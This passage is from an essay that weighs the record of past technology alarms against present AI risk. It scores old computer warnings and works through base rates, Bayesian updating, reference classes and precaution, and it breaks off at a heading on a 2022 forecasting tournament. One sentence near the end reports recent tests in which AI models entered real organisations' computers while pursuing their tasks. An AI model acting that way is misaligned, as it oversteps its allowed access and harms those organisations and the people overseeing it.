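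Luu also looked informally at some well-known pessimists and thought they had done no better than the optimists. His main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". This very confident forecast was a false alarm. Ehrlich had said that the famines would come whatever crash programmes the world began, so his defenders cannot easily claim that his warning averted them. Luu did not score a full sample of pessimists, so we cannot estimate from his impression how often such warnings fail.

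## What separated accurate warnings from overreaction

A few writers have compared past alarms with one another rather than scoring technology forecasts. Some conclude that panic is the normal response to a new technology, and others conclude that false alarms are rare. They disagree largely because they collected different kinds of cases.

### The case that panic is normal

*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Thierer thinks technopanics depend on "threat inflation", stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would support. Journalists, campaigners, politicians and firms that sell protection can all gain from it, and they repeat one another's claims until those claims seem like common knowledge.

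Two of his examples are convincing. In 1995 Time ran a cover story on internet pornography that relied largely on a study's estimate that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had quoted it, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material online. In November 2011 an Illinois intelligence centre reported that hackers had got into a water utility's computers, and newspapers described a foreign attack that had knocked out a pump. Federal investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated reason.

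His evidence is weaker on the fear, around 2006, that predators would use social networks to abduct children. He cites a federal survey in which only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions were the kind parents fear most, in which a stranger takes the child far away. The survey shows that such abductions had been rare, but it came out in 2002, before these networks were popular, so it can't show whether the networks were making them more common.

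Thierer chose his cases to illustrate an argument, so they show that threat inflation happens but not how often. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. The label "technopanic" describes how people react, and people also react intensely to real dangers.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle. People start to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists begin almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can agree, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime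 dramas on radio and film. Later researchers asked nearly the same questions about comics, television, video games and social media.

Nearly all of Orben's examples are media that children use for leisure, and she did not score the fears as true or false. Her account also gives sceptics less support than it seems to, because if panics end when something newer comes along, the end of a panic doesn't show that the fear was wrong. Americans stopped arguing about automation in 1966, years before workers in middle-paid jobs began to lose ground. Orben expects somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants faster research so that people can spot it in time.

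Explaining why people fear a technology doesn't show whether it is dangerous. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how personal experience affects which technologies people think endanger the young. They state that they make no claim about whether any of those technologies is harmful.

### The case that false alarms are rare

Critics of safety regulation like to list scares that came to nothing. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 health and environmental warnings that somebody had called false or excessive. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and interviewed experts, but four earlier works supplied most of the cases. They confirmed four false alarms out of the 88:

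- the American plan to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976
- cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to let companies irradiate food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease caused heavy losses again

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist. They classed 28 of the other 84 cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. Regulators had not acted in 11 others. In 7, including fears about computer screens, the critics had considered too narrow a range of harms. In the last 6, removing one danger risked creating another.

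Four out of 88, or about 5%, is not the base rate of false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreaction and measured how often those held up. Their rules also make an accusation hard to prove. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong and frightened many parents, but it isn't one of the four because no regulator acted on it. Even if all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the real risks would outnumber the false alarms by 28 to 15.

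The 28 also include dangers that were real but smaller than people had feared. Critics said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 federal assessment found no known harm to most forests, but real harm to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the East. Hansen and Tickner are right to call this a real risk, but a writer looking for threat inflation could also rightly call it an exaggeration.

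Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a sample better suited to estimating a base rate. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in his book publisher's magazine, *Resources*, he took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them with decades of hindsight. He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 false, a false alarm rate of about 42%. Judges can disagree even with hindsight. The review calls the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

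*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, defends warnings that people now mock. People once said that machines would take textile workers' jobs, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that books would weaken memory. According to the essay, all of this happened, at least in part. People who valued reciting long poems from memory lost what they had feared losing, and later generations find the warning silly because they value other things.

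The essay concedes that the old critics got many details wrong and that the benefits outweighed the losses. It uses hand-picked examples and no data. It also interprets some warnings generously, treating "coffee shops will destroy society" as a clumsy way of saying that coffee shops would breed rebels. Almost any warning can be made to look accurate this way. But algon33 is right that judgments of these warnings depend partly on values. Someone who doesn't mind companies recording their movements may say that Arthur Miller's privacy warnings failed, even though companies now keep the records he described.

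### Thirteen computer warnings

The table below covers thirteen warnings about computers made between 1950 and 1985, with six features that might separate accurate warnings from false ones:

- Shown: somebody had already demonstrated the fault in practice.
- Insider: an author had worked on or studied the kind of system that the warning said would fail. For a warning about jobs, that system is the economy.
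- Bounded: the author said what the danger applied to and what it left alone.
- Counter-forces: the author discussed something that might prevent the harm.
- No slump: a recession had not already produced the harm in question. Only warnings about jobs can fail this test.
- Spread: the danger came from machines already in use, or the author allowed about twenty years for new ones to spread.

A "no" means that the feature was missing or doubtful.

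| Warning | Deadline | Verdict | Shown | Insider | Bounded | Counter-forces | No slump | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than the 1930s | About 1970 | Failed | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wiener, 1960: machines pursue the purpose given, not the one meant | None | Held up, worst case undecided | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael, 1962: computers leave even office and service workers jobless | About 1982 | Failed on joblessness | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
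| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964: a permanent jobless class | Soon | Failed | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Good, 1965: an intelligence explosion | Probably before 2000 | Undecided, date wrong | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | n/a |
| Gallagher, 1966: the national data center turns into a store of dossiers | None | Averted | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Ware, 1967: outsiders break into shared computers | None | Held up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
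| Miller, 1971: organisations link personal files, and intruders target them | None | Mostly early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bemer, 1971: two-digit years cause errors | 2000 | Averted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weizenbaum, 1976: organisations depend on programs nobody understands | None | Held up on dependence | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979: 5 million unemployed in Britain | 2000 | Failed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
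| Leontief, 1983: workers go the way of horses | None | Undecided | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Parnas, 1985: nobody can trust a missile shield's software | None | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a |

Six of these warnings were sound, meaning that the harm happened, even if late, or that people prevented it. Four were wrong, and three are undecided.

### Which features track the verdicts

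The sound warnings differed from the failures most clearly in scope. Five of the six sound warnings made limited claims, while all four failures made broad ones. The exception was Weizenbaum, who made a sweeping claim about dependence on computers and was right. A forecast can give exact figures and still be broad. Jenkins and Sherman named a country, a number and a year, but their forecast covered a whole economy.

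All four failed warnings predicted mass unemployment and none of the sound ones did, so any feature the job warnings lacked will seem to separate sound warnings from failures. Comparing broad and narrow warnings on the same subject helps with this problem, and the narrower claim did better each time. Predictions that automation would hurt particular groups of workers did much better than predictions of the end of work. Miller was largely right about linked files, while the widespread conformity that others feared hasn't appeared. The year 2000 fault was real in old ledgers, but society did not collapse.

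Narrow warnings are more likely to prove accurate partly because fewer things have to go wrong for them to come true. A warning's scope therefore helps in judging how far to believe it, but is a poor guide to how much to worry, because broad harms are worse if they happen. A warning of human extinction can hardly be narrow, however good the evidence for it.

A demonstrated fault is strong evidence for a warning. Three of the sound warnings had one, and none of the failures did. The lack of one is much weaker evidence against a warning. Ware's and Gallagher's warnings were sound, although Ware had no attacks to report in 1967 and Gallagher was objecting to a center that nobody had built. Saccharin is an exception of the opposite kind, since researchers had shown that it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people. A demonstration therefore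 has to come with a reason to think that the result will carry over to the case that matters.

Insiders wrote four of the six sound warnings and one of the four failures, the Triple Revolution memorandum, whose signatories included the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Gallagher was a congressman and Miller a lawyer, yet both judged the dangers of computer files well, perhaps because those dangers depended more on what officials and companies would do than on how the machines worked. Insiders can also be wrong to reassure people. Arthur Samuel, who built the draughts program that Wiener discussed, rejected a warning that turned out to be largely sound.

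Four of the sound warnings discussed forces that might prevent the harm they predicted, but so did two of the failures, so discussing such forces helped less than one might expect. Michael answered the argument that service industries would hire displaced workers, and the Ad Hoc Committee knew that military spending was holding unemployment down. Both considered what might prevent mass joblessness but underestimated it.

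All six sound warnings pass the slump test and three of the four failures don't, but this overstates how well the test works, because warnings about break-ins or faulty dates pass automatically. Of the five warnings about jobs, only Wiener's in 1950 came when no recession was keeping unemployment high, and it was still one of the four failures. The business cycle probably explains when people listen to warnings about jobs better than it explains which of those warnings are right.

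A realistic view of how machines spread also does little to separate true warnings from false ones, though it is more useful for judging dates. Ware and Bemer wrote about machines already in use, and the dangers they described arrived roughly when expected. Miller did not say how soon storage and matching would become cheap, and most of what he described came decades later. Michael allowed twenty years, which was about right for office work, but he was still wrong about mass joblessness.

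### Choosing features with hindsight

Anyone who picks features after learning the outcomes can find some that fit. One way to check for this is to choose the features using only the warnings made before 1967, then test them on the later ones. Of the five early warnings that have a verdict, Wiener's 1960 warning and Gallagher's were sound, and the three about jobs failed. Scope sorts all five correctly, and the slump test sorts four. A demonstrated fault can't separate the sound warnings from the failed ones because none of the five had one, and the other features do little better than chance.

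Five of the later warnings can now be called right or wrong. Judging by scope gives the right answer for Ware, Miller, Bemer, and Jenkins and Sherman, and the wrong one for Weizenbaum. But someone who believed all five warnings would also have been right four times. The slump test gets all five right, though only because it singles out the one warning about jobs. The features therefore pass this check, but it was an easy one.

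This sorting was also done in hindsight, so it was not a real forecast. Nobody in 1967 could have known all the verdicts, especially the one on Wiener's 1960 warning, because the best evidence for it dates from 2026. Whoever marks the features also knows how each warning turned out. Wiener's warning gets a "yes" for scope because he was worried about machines whose mistakes people could not notice in time, but a stricter reader could mark it "no". Scope would then correctly sort only four of the five early warnings.

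Mazur's findings are a fairer test because they come from health alarms. Resources reports that warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also true more often when no other health threats were already in the news. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true, which suggests that a threat may be real even when it is exaggerated.

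The rule about sources fits Ware, an engineer at RAND, and the Ad Hoc Committee, a group of campaigners. The rule about timing fits Bemer, who gave his warning in 1971 when few others did, and the Committee, which wrote when alarm about automation was high. Gallagher is an exception to both rules, since his objection was sound even though he was an elected official speaking amid widespread fear of data banks. Rachel Carson is a similar exception among Mazur's cases. She warned about the pesticide DDT soon after the cranberry scare, as a writer rather than a scientist at a research institution.

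The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm, even though it came from experts at public health agencies, concerned one virus, and had nothing to do with a recession. These features can help with a first sorting of warnings, but they cannot replace examining the evidence for each one.

### Averted and imaginary harms

To tell an averted harm from an imaginary one, it helps to ask whether the action reduced the cause of the danger and what happened where nobody acted.

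Nitrites are a good example of the first. Producers use these salts to cure bacon and ham, and in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal food poisoning, so the US government did not ban them. In 1978 it told producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner add that the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its former level.

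Critics later called the nitrite scare one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. They were wrong to treat the lack of disaster as proof of this, because measurements show that producers had removed much of the suspected cause. It is reasonable to say that the exposure was averted, but less certain that disease was, because the measurements don't show how many cancers the change prevented, if any.

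Swine flu illustrates the second question. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that new strains of flu always led to major epidemics. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Only about 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, so it cannot explain why the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

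A false alarm is not always an overreaction. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, given what officials knew and how many people might have died. The speed of the programme is easier to criticise. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the disease-control agency and some colleagues rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly debated it. Meanwhile, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became mildly ill. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the agency suspended the programme. Vaccinated people were several times more likely than others to get the disease.

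Programmers had seen the year 2000 fault cause errors in tests, and repairs removed those errors, which supports Bemer's warning. The predictions of collapse are harder to defend, because places that did little to fix the fault had few serious problems.

The evidence that Gallagher's warning was accurate is thinner, because the data center he opposed never operated. Later problems with SAVE, the linked system for checking citizenship, make it likely that his opposition prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much.

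## How much the record should change an estimate of AI risk

People who cite past false alarms as a reason to discount present fears about AI rarely say by how much. A record of old warnings can change how much weight to give the fact that people are alarmed, and it can supply a base rate for the harm itself. Elementary probability shows the size of each effect. The numbers below are round figures chosen to illustrate the reasoning and keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of what AI will do.

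### An alarm as testimony

Suppose a reader knows little about a new technology and gives it a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Experts then warn about it. If experts warn about 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of safe ones, then out of 1,000 such technologies, they would warn about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 285 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of their 330 warnings would be correct, so the reader's estimate should rise from 5% to about 14%.

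The reader then studies history and concludes that people raise alarms about 80% of safe technologies. That makes 760 false warnings alongside the 45 correct ones, so the alarm raises the estimate only to about 5.6%.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio was 3 in the first case (90% divided by 30%) and about 1.1 in the second. An alarm with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

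So a long record of false alarms can cancel most of the effect of a new alarm, but it can barely lower the estimate below its starting point. Even if people raised an alarm about every safe technology, the estimate would be 4.5%.

False alarms also don't weaken arguments about the technology itself. A test result that is four times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise an estimate of the risk from 5.6% to 19%, or from 14% to 39%. A reader who distrusts alarms ends up with the lower figure, but the result multiplies the odds by four in both cases.

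This sum counts some evidence twice if the test result is what alarmed the experts. Someone who has studied the experts' evidence should give little extra weight to their alarm, so learning that earlier alarms were false should change that person's estimate little. The record matters most to people who have to rely on what others say about AI, which on some questions is nearly everyone.

Nobody has measured the share of safe products that attract warnings, which is the figure needed for the calculation. Allan Mazur found that 13 of 31 health warnings were false, but that doesn't tell us how many safe products there were in total. Those 13 false alarms would be a rate of 81% if the same years had produced only 16 safe products, and 13% if they had produced 100. People who collect old scares have no reason to record the safe products that frightened nobody.

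A failed warning should also reduce trust in its author more if the author sounded certain. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Suppose one person thinks each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, another thinks the chance is zero, and a listener at first trusts them equally. After three shipments and no strike, the listener should still give the first person's view a 48.5% chance of being right. If that person had put the chance at 90% each time, the figure would be about 0.1%.

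Wiener and the Ad Hoc Committee gave no probabilities, but they wrote about mass unemployment with little sign of doubt, so they deserve something closer to the larger penalty. It is less clear why that penalty should also apply to different people warning about different machines 60 years later.

### The record as a base rate

The other way to use the record is to ignore who was alarmed and count how often the harm occurred. Suppose a reader starts with an estimate of 10% but isn't sure of it. Statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a beta distribution, which has two numbers that work like counts of earlier cases. Beta(1,9) is about equivalent to having seen one case in which the harm occurred and nine in which it didn't. Its average is 10%, and it leaves a 13% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

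The reader then adds new cases to the counts. Adding ten fully comparable warnings, none of which came true, changes the counts to 1 and 19 and lowers the estimate to 5%. But if the reader thinks each old case is only a fifth as informative about AI as a fully comparable one, the ten count as two. The counts are then 1 and 11, and the estimate is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

The result also depends on how firmly the reader held the first estimate. If an estimate of 10% carries as much weight as 100 earlier cases, ten comparable failed alarms would lower it only to 9.1%. If it was close to a guess and carries the weight of one case, they would lower it to 0.9%.

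These calculations treat each case as independent, but many old warnings were not. The four failed warnings of mass unemployment were about the same few decades, mostly in one country, and they failed largely for the same reason: people could still do the work that new spending created. They are therefore weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

In a small sample, one warning that came true can change the estimate a lot. If one of the ten comparable warnings had come true, the estimate would be 2 in 20, the same as before the warnings were counted. Deciding whether a warning was false, early or averted can therefore matter more than finding another dozen scares.

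### Which cases count

The figures already given for computer warnings and health alarms show how much the choice of cases matters. Every row in this table starts from 10% and treats each case as fully comparable.

| Past warnings | Sound | Failed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer warnings with a verdict | 6 | 4 | 35% |
| Computer warnings about mass unemployment | 0 | 4 | 7% |
| Computer warnings about anything else | 6 | 0 | 44% |
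| Mazur's health warnings | 18 | 13 | 46% |

The computer warnings are not a random sample, so none of these figures is a serious estimate for AI. They do show that the answer can fall almost anywhere from 7% to 46%, depending on what a person decides AI resembles.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An airliner belongs to the classes of all aircraft, planes of its model and planes flown by its airline, and each class has a different crash rate. One way to avoid a contradiction is to say that every probability is relative to some class, but a passenger deciding whether to board still has to choose which rate to use.

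AI is harder to assign to a reference class than an airliner is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies and stayed under human control. It contrasts this view with the tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a species will look at what happened to other animals when humans arrived and get a much grimmer base rate. Choosing between these classes requires inside-view knowledge of how AI systems behave and who can stop them, so the outside view cannot settle the matter alone.

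The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people use "outside view" to mean almost anything. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, and researchers have good evidence that this works. He was also hearing it used for loose analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias, and the sense that a claim is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, while the rest benefited from that method's reputation.

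Kokotajlo wanted people to say which method they were using, and he had no objection to reference classes or the other methods. By his standard, a reference class has many cases that closely resemble the new one, while an analogy can have few cases and a weaker resemblance. Boran's list, which includes nanomachines and bicycle face, is a set of analogies. Beck's two centuries of machines that threatened jobs come closer to a reference class.

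One reviewer of the essay thought banning the term "outside view" went too far. The reviewer argued that people misuse plenty of good words, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer is probably right that the term should not be banned, but Kokotajlo is right that "the outside view" is not a single thing a sceptic can cite.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how people choose their examples. One more groundless fear should change nobody's estimate of AI risk, because everyone already knew that some fears had been groundless. This applies to the popular argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. It also applies to a longer list if someone compiled it by looking for false alarms. Suppose that only 20% of past warnings were false. Ten warnings drawn at random would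 almost never all be false, but someone who searched through 100 warnings could expect to find about 20 false ones and could publish the best ten. An opponent could make an equally one-sided list of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

### Early warnings about a growing danger

The base-rate calculation assumes the risk is the same in every case. Alexander's main example is a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500. The patient now considers the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

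The doctor warned each time only that the next dose might kill, and never predicted that 100 milligrams would. Alexander applies this to people who mocked SB 1047, a California bill on testing the largest AI models, on the grounds that smaller models had once caused worry and turned out to be safe. By the same reasoning, the weak computers of 1965 were like a very small dose, and surviving them showed little about the risk from more powerful ones.

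Alexander sees that this reasoning could excuse any number of failed warnings. He imagines a woman who says before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. The danger doesn't grow with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. The drug is different because every substance is poisonous at some dose.

Much depends on whether AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That kind of misuse is hard to dispute, but loss of control is more open to dispute because people may get better at controlling AI as it becomes more capable.

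A run of safe steps in AI capability can weaken the belief that AI will ever become dangerous and still strengthen the case for care over the next step. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will become dangerous at one of ten steps, with each step equally likely. The first step then has a 9% chance of being the dangerous one. After nine safe steps, the person should be only 47% sure that the danger exists at all. But the whole 47% now falls on the tenth step, which looks about five times as risky as the first one did.

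The example works because it has only ten steps. Nobody knows how many steps there are for AI, so a person who expects danger can always say it will come at a later one. Sceptics can fairly ask what level of capability, if reached safely, would change that person's mind.

### Harms that leave no witnesses

Anyone able to check the record will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the past risk was 1% or 50%. The failure of every earlier prediction of extinction is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it appears.

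Some people think that survival is still evidence that past risks were low. In their analogy, a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning holds.

The dispute hardly matters for AI, because no machine before the present generation could plausibly have killed everyone, so surviving earlier computers was not a test. It matters more for nuclear weapons, where near misses are useful evidence because people live to record them. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, for example, gave some idea of how the safeguards performed, which survival alone did not.

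### The case for starting from past cases

The outside view still has value, and it has better evidence behind it than most ways of thinking about the future. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

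The expert had known all this when he gave his own optimistic estimate but had not thought to use it. The team carried on, the book took eight years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman admits that the accuracy of the forecast was a fluke. He argues that planners can't foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials that will delay them, but that the record of earlier teams already includes their effects.

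Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found the same problem in large building projects. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved over the 70 years his cost data covered. He recommends choosing a class of similar finished projects, finding the spread of their results, and placing the new project within that spread.

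Planners usually object that their project is unique. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency to see every problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg argues that truly unique projects are rare, and that a project is often new only to the people planning it.

This finding is a problem for anyone who says that AI is different, because people have said the same about nearly every project that went on to behave like the others. Like a project plan, a story about how AI might escape control has many steps, each of which seems reasonable to its author. Detail makes such a story more convincing, even though each extra step makes it less probable.

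But the research is mainly about planners who took the inside view and expected too little trouble. If the finding applies to AI, it applies most directly to a company that expects to make a powerful system safe on schedule, and taking the outside view would then raise the estimate of risk. The studies do not show that people who warn of disasters overestimate trouble to the same degree.

Flyvbjerg also warns that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Advanced AI may well be such a technology and lead to such outcomes. Kahneman's advice to treat the base rate as an anchor and then adjust it for what is known about the case still applies, and the calculations above follow it.

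### Whether the present is special

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer gives a broader reason for doubt. He assumes a long life of 100 years and, conservatively, a human history of 300,000 years, past and future. The chance that a given person's life overlaps with the most important period in that history is then about 0.03%, after correcting a misplaced decimal point in his figure. He adds that people naturally overrate their own time because they are in it.

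Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this sum works for asteroids, which are equally likely to strike in any century, but not for events that depend on people or technology. Nuclear weapons and AI, for example, could not have appeared 180,000 years ago. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, and by a rough measure of proportional economic growth, about 20% of all progress has taken place in deBoer's lifetime.

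Alexander guesses that any one great technological advance had about a 15% chance of falling within deBoer's lifetime. He doubles this to roughly 30% for another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because there have been two. He suggests perhaps 7% for the end of humanity, with much less confidence.

Alexander's objection is sound, but his figures have weak support. He partly based the 15% on a glance at a chart of productivity, and two revolutions are a very small sample. The 30% is also the chance of a huge change, which need not be a disaster. Alexander himself says that evidence should quickly override such starting figures, just as a newborn with about a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles should discard that number on seeing the Hollywood sign.

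deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, makes a better case from history. People in many religions and political movements have believed that the world was about to end or be reborn. More recently, scientists and futurists expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine and daily life, and he judges its results notoriously underwhelming. This bears on the first calculation more than the second. If people proclaim a turning point in every age, the proclamation has a likelihood ratio near 1, and readers should look past it to the evidence.

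deBoer calls it easily the best bet that tomorrow will be more or less like today. For a single day that is nearly always true. But a world with a 99.99% chance of getting through each day without a great upheaval has only a one in three chance of getting through 30 years without one. His essay also denies that AI models can reason, which is hard to maintain now that they lead a quarter of the research work at one of the companies that make them.

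### Slow institutions

Past cases are more persuasive when there is a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

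They also don't rule out that AI will automate AI research. They argue that most tests of this use tasks where a computer can easily verify success, and that AI does much worse on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is useful evidence against an imminent runaway, though they plan to repeat the test as models improve. A company could also speed up its research considerably with agents that handle only the parts a computer can check.

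Their argument is strongest for jobs, because an employer has to reorganise before a machine can replace anybody. It is weaker for misuse, because a criminal with a capable model doesn't need an institution's approval to use it. Slow institutions can even make that danger worse, since hospitals and water companies may take years to strengthen their defences. Kapoor and colleagues seem to accept this, as they expect capable models to remain widely available and call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

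### From job loss to extinction

The record has the most evidence about jobs, so it should lower an estimate of mass unemployment more than any other estimate, but only to a point. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will still be able to do most of the new work that AI creates, as they could with earlier technologies. Suppose also that mass unemployment is 5% likely if they can and 40% likely if they can't. The overall estimate is then 12%, and 8 of those 12 percentage points come from the case where they can't. If past false alarms persuaded a reader to lower the 5% to 1%, the overall estimate would still be almost 9%. Lowering it much further would require evidence about what AI can do, which the alarms of the 1960s can't provide.

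The record should raise the estimated probability of a narrower claim, that AI will hurt particular groups of workers. Earlier automation hurt some groups while total employment held up.

Misuse and accidents have already happened with ordinary computers and with AI, so the open questions are how often they will happen and how bad they will get. Past incidents are a good guide to the common, smaller harms but not to the worst ones, which may be too rare to have happened yet. If one incident in a thousand were a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in the first hundred. AI may also change how likely these harms are by giving unskilled attackers abilities that used to take years to learn.

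Old cases should hardly change an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. If ten earlier machines each count as a twentieth of a comparable case, an estimate of 10% falls to 9.5%. The failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s are a reason to distrust confident predictions of when future machines will arrive, but they have little bearing on what those machines would do. Recent tests, in which AI models entered real organisations' computers while pursuing their tasks, deserve much more weight than any evidence from that period.

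The record helps least with estimating the risk of extinction. Alarms about the end of the world are so common that a new one adds little by itself, and the lack of past extinctions provides almost no reassurance. A reader has to estimate the probability of each step instead. Suppose that loss of control has a 10% chance, that it leads to a worldwide disaster 20% of the time, and that such a disaster kills everyone 30% of the time. The risk of extinction is then 0.6%, and doubling all three figures raises it eightfold, to 4.8%. Someone who reports a single confident number for extinction, high or low, is probably hiding a lot of doubt about the steps.

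### Probability and precaution

Precautions can be worth taking even if the estimate of AI risk is low. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the probability of the harm, the size of the loss, how much of the risk the precaution removes, and what people would have to give up for it.

Suppose that some misuse of AI has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that a $2 billion safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard saves $5 billion on average, so it is worth buying. If the government cuts its estimate to 0.5% because of past false alarms, the safeguard still saves $2.5 billion and is still worth buying. That changes only if the estimate drops below 0.4%, so two people can disagree sharply about the probability and still agree to buy the safeguard. If a safeguard with the same effect cost $100 billion, it would be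 worth buying only if the estimate were above 20%.

Anyone weighing a precaution has to count the harm it could do. The 1976 swine flu programme gave some people a nerve disease, and delaying a useful AI system could mean losing lives it would have saved. It also matters whether people can respond after the harm starts. Governments can do so with rising unemployment, though late help is worse than early help, but not with a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

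Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous, because anyone can justify any expense by naming a large enough disaster and insisting that its probability is above zero. There is no accepted rule for how small a probability must be before it is reasonable to ignore. A sensible minimum is to ask for some evidence that the danger is real, such as a demonstrated fault, before multiplying its probability by the loss of humanity's whole future.

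People with very different estimates have agreed on a good deal. Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with some of his opponents. AI 2027 is a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon far surpasses people. The two camps agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should disclose more and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring. They also agreed that the rest of the economy should keep adopting AI.

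## What forecasters estimate when they use history

Experienced forecasters usually start from the record of similar cases. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked such forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Their estimates were far lower than those of AI specialists, and both groups' estimates hardly changed after months of argument.

### The 2022 tournament

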